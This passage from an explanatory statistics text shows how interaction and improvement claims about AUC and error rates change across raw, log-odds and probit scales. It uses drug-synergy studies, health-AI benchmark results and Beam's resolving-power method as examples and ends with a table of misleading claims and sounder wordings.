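- *Log-odds*: ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the AUC or share.
- *Probit*: Φ⁻¹(p), the function used earlier to turn an AUC into a separation.

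The comparison should then include only claims that hold on all three scales, unless there is a good reason to choose one. Money can justify the choice, for example, if every ungrounded answer costs the same to correct. The log-odds and probit scales have similar shapes, so agreement between them adds little evidence. Even if an interaction appears on all three scales, another scale might remove it.

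#### When the scale defines "no interaction"

Whether two cancer drugs count as *synergistic*, meaning that they do more together than expected, depends on how researchers calculate the expected effect. Suppose one drug leaves 50% of cells alive, another leaves 40%, and together they leave 30%. Under Bliss independence, researchers multiply the two shares to get an expected survival of 20%, so they conclude that the drugs hinder each other. Under the highest single agent method, the expected survival is the 40% that the better drug leaves alone, so they conclude that the same drugs are synergistic.

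*A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* (Asiaee, Long and colleagues, 2026) applied these and two other methods to 391,652 experiments. One method found synergy and another found the opposite in 21 to 34% of experiments, depending on the pair. Some of these scores may have been close to zero, where a small change reverses the sign. But the methods also disagreed about the strongest results. For one pair, only 36% of the experiments in either method's top 5% were in both.

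Asiaee and colleagues propose a test that defines "no interaction" as effects that add up on the log-odds scale. They acknowledge that no scale is always correct and recommend reporting results on two or more when the right one is uncertain.

A team that combines two interventions on a model has the same problem. Suppose a system gives these numbers of ungrounded answers per 1,000:

| Intervention | Ungrounded answers |
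|---|---|
| Neither | 200 |
| New training only | 120 |
| New retriever only | 100 |
| Both | 50 |

Of 200 ungrounded answers per 1,000, the training alone removes 80 and the retriever alone removes 100. Together they leave 50. If the reductions added up, 20 would remain, so the result looks like interference. But the training alone leaves 60% of the ungrounded answers and the retriever alone leaves 50%. If these shares multiplied, 60 would remain, so the same result looks like synergy. The team can make its decision without settling this. Adding the training to the new retriever prevents another 50 ungrounded answers per 1,000, which the team can compare with the cost of training.

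#### A gain that changes places

Pollet and McDermott (2026), in *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*, report enough results to run the check on real AUCs. They rebuilt 12 algorithms that make predictions from hospital records and tested them on two datasets, MIMIC-IV and NWICU. Each dataset had ten clinical tasks written by experts, such as predicting kidney injury within 48 hours, and ten generated tasks, which involve predicting whether a randomly chosen event will occur within a randomly chosen period.

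They trained one of the algorithms, MEDS-EIC-AR, with and without *pretraining*, an earlier stage in which it learns to predict the next event in a patient's record. The raw gains below are theirs. The values in the other two columns come from applying the transformations to their published AUCs for each task and then averaging.

| Setting | Raw gain (points of AUC) | Gain in log-odds | Gain in probit |
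|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, clinical | 2.08 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| MIMIC-IV, generated | 1.39 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| NWICU, clinical | 5.61 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| NWICU, generated | 5.06 | 0.34 | 0.19 |

On MIMIC-IV, pretraining seems to help clinical tasks more than generated tasks on the raw scale, but less on the other two scales. The claim that pretraining helps clinical tasks more therefore fails the check. The raw scale compresses improvements at high AUCs, and the AUCs on the generated tasks were already mostly above 0.90. The claim that the average gain was larger on NWICU than on MIMIC-IV passes for both kinds of task.

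The safest claim is that the pretrained version had the higher AUC on all 40 tasks. This doesn't require comparing the sizes of the gains, and it remains true on any scale that preserves the order of the scores.

### How AUC differences carry over to other tasks

Pollet and McDermott mainly asked whether a comparison made in one setting holds in another. They ranked the 12 algorithms by mean AUC in each of the four settings and counted how many of the 66 pairs of algorithms had the same order in two settings. Agreement ranged from 76% to 92%, compared with an average of 50% for random rankings. They conclude that generated tasks, which need no work from doctors, are good enough for a first comparison of algorithms.

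Individual tasks were less consistent. The next table shows how often the order of two algorithms on a single task was the reverse of their order on average, and how much of the variation in AUC came from particular algorithms doing unusually well or badly on particular tasks.

| Setting | Comparisons reversed | Variation from interaction |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, generated | 8.3% | 8.2% |
| NWICU, generated | 10.9% | 9.0% |
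| MIMIC-IV, clinical | 15.2% | 23.9% |
| NWICU, clinical | 16.7% | 24.4% |

On clinical tasks, about one comparison in six went against the average. Some of these reversals are probably noise, because a clinical task could have as few as 40 cases in its smaller class, while a generated task had at least 150. By Pollet and McDermott's rule of thumb, the standard error of an AUC can be as high as 0.08 with 40 cases and 0.04 with 150. But noise is unlikely to explain all of them, because the algorithms' rankings on the two datasets were more alike when the clinical question was the same (average rank correlation 0.60) than when it was different (0.44).

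Averages can also hide close results. The algorithm MEDS-Tab-large ranked first in all four settings, but on MIMIC-IV's generated tasks its mean AUC equalled the runner-up's to four decimal places (0.9514), and the runner-up did better on seven of the ten tasks.

The study covers only two datasets, and its intervals do not include the variation from retraining the same algorithm. It suggests that a new detector's ranking averaged over ten tasks is a fairly good guide to other settings, and that its result on a single task is a weaker guide.

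### Resolving power

A team may have to choose a score for comparing many versions of a detector before it measures the best ones directly. *Resolving power* (Beam, 2023) proposes a four-step method for choosing the score that can distinguish the smallest differences in quality. How small a difference a score can distinguish depends on how much it rises when the detector improves and how much it varies between samples.

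1. Describe how the detector's scores are distributed in each class, the base rate and the sample size.
2. Move the two classes apart in small steps, and record each score, such as AUC or the area under the precision–recall curve, at every step.
3. Draw many random samples at the level of quality that matters, and find each score's 95% interval.
4. Convert the intervals to a common scale, for which Beam uses AUC, and compare their widths. Resolving power is 1 divided by the width.

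The conversion matters because a score can have a narrow interval and still hardly change with improvement. Beam gives an example with 69,973 hospital records, in which a simple model predicts which diabetes patients will be readmitted.

| Score | 95% interval | Width | Width on the AUC scale | Resolving power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.6391 to 0.6535 | 0.0144 | 0.0144 | 69 |
| Precision–recall area | 0.1601 to 0.1732 | 0.0131 | 0.0250 | 40 |

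The area under the precision–recall curve has a narrower interval on its own scale than ROC AUC does, but it can separate two models only if they differ much more in quality.

In simulations with normally distributed scores, AUC usually had greater resolving power than the precision–recall area. The precision–recall area did better only for excellent models, with an AUC of 0.95, when the base rate was 20% or lower. Beam then chose between versions of a model 499 times using each score. The two scores led to different choices 218 times. In those cases, the version chosen using AUC had the higher AUC on new data 67% of the time and the higher precision–recall area 61% of the time. The average benefit was small, at 0.0037 in AUC and 0.0017 in precision–recall area.

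Beam justifies using AUC as the common scale partly by stating that equal differences in it "represent equal differences in amount". That is true of the number of correctly ordered pairs, but in his normal model, equal steps in AUC require larger and larger shifts between the classes. His comparison of scores still holds when the intervals are narrow, because converting from AUC to separation would stretch both intervals by nearly the same factor. A bigger assumption is that real improvements resemble adding a constant to every score in one class.

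High resolving power makes a score useful for finding the better detector, but not for describing how much better it is. Beam advises teams to describe their final model with the measure they care about, even if they used AUC to search for it.

### Five claims and how to word them

Each claim in this table starts from correct arithmetic. The third column gives a wording that the same results can support.

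| Claim | Fault | Wording that holds |
|---|---|---|
| "The new detector has a 50% better AUC" (0.60 to 0.90) | The percentage depends on where the scale starts, and random scores already reach about 0.50. | "On the same outputs, AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.90, so 30 more pairs in every 100 are in the right order." |
| "Signal A brought twice the improvement of signal B" (0.70 to 0.80, and 0.90 to 0.95) | A's gain is twice B's in AUC, but B's is larger in separation, 0.51 against 0.45. | "A corrected a net 10 pairs in every 100, starting from 0.70. B corrected a net 5, starting from 0.90." |
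| "Training helps weaker models more" (50% to 60% grounded, and 90% to 94%) | The weaker model gains more in percentage points, but the stronger one gains more in log-odds and probit. | "Per 1,000 answers, training added 100 grounded ones in the weaker model and 40 in the stronger." |
| "Pretraining improves AUC by 3.5 points" (an average over four settings) | The average treats a point as worth the same on every dataset and changes with the mix of datasets. | "Pretraining raised AUC on all 40 tasks, by an average of 1.4 to 5.6 points depending on the setting." |
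| "The combined score is significantly better" (p = 0.020) | The p-value depends on the sample size as well as the difference. | "AUC was 0.915 against 0.902, a difference of 0.013 (95% interval about 0.002 to 0.024)." |
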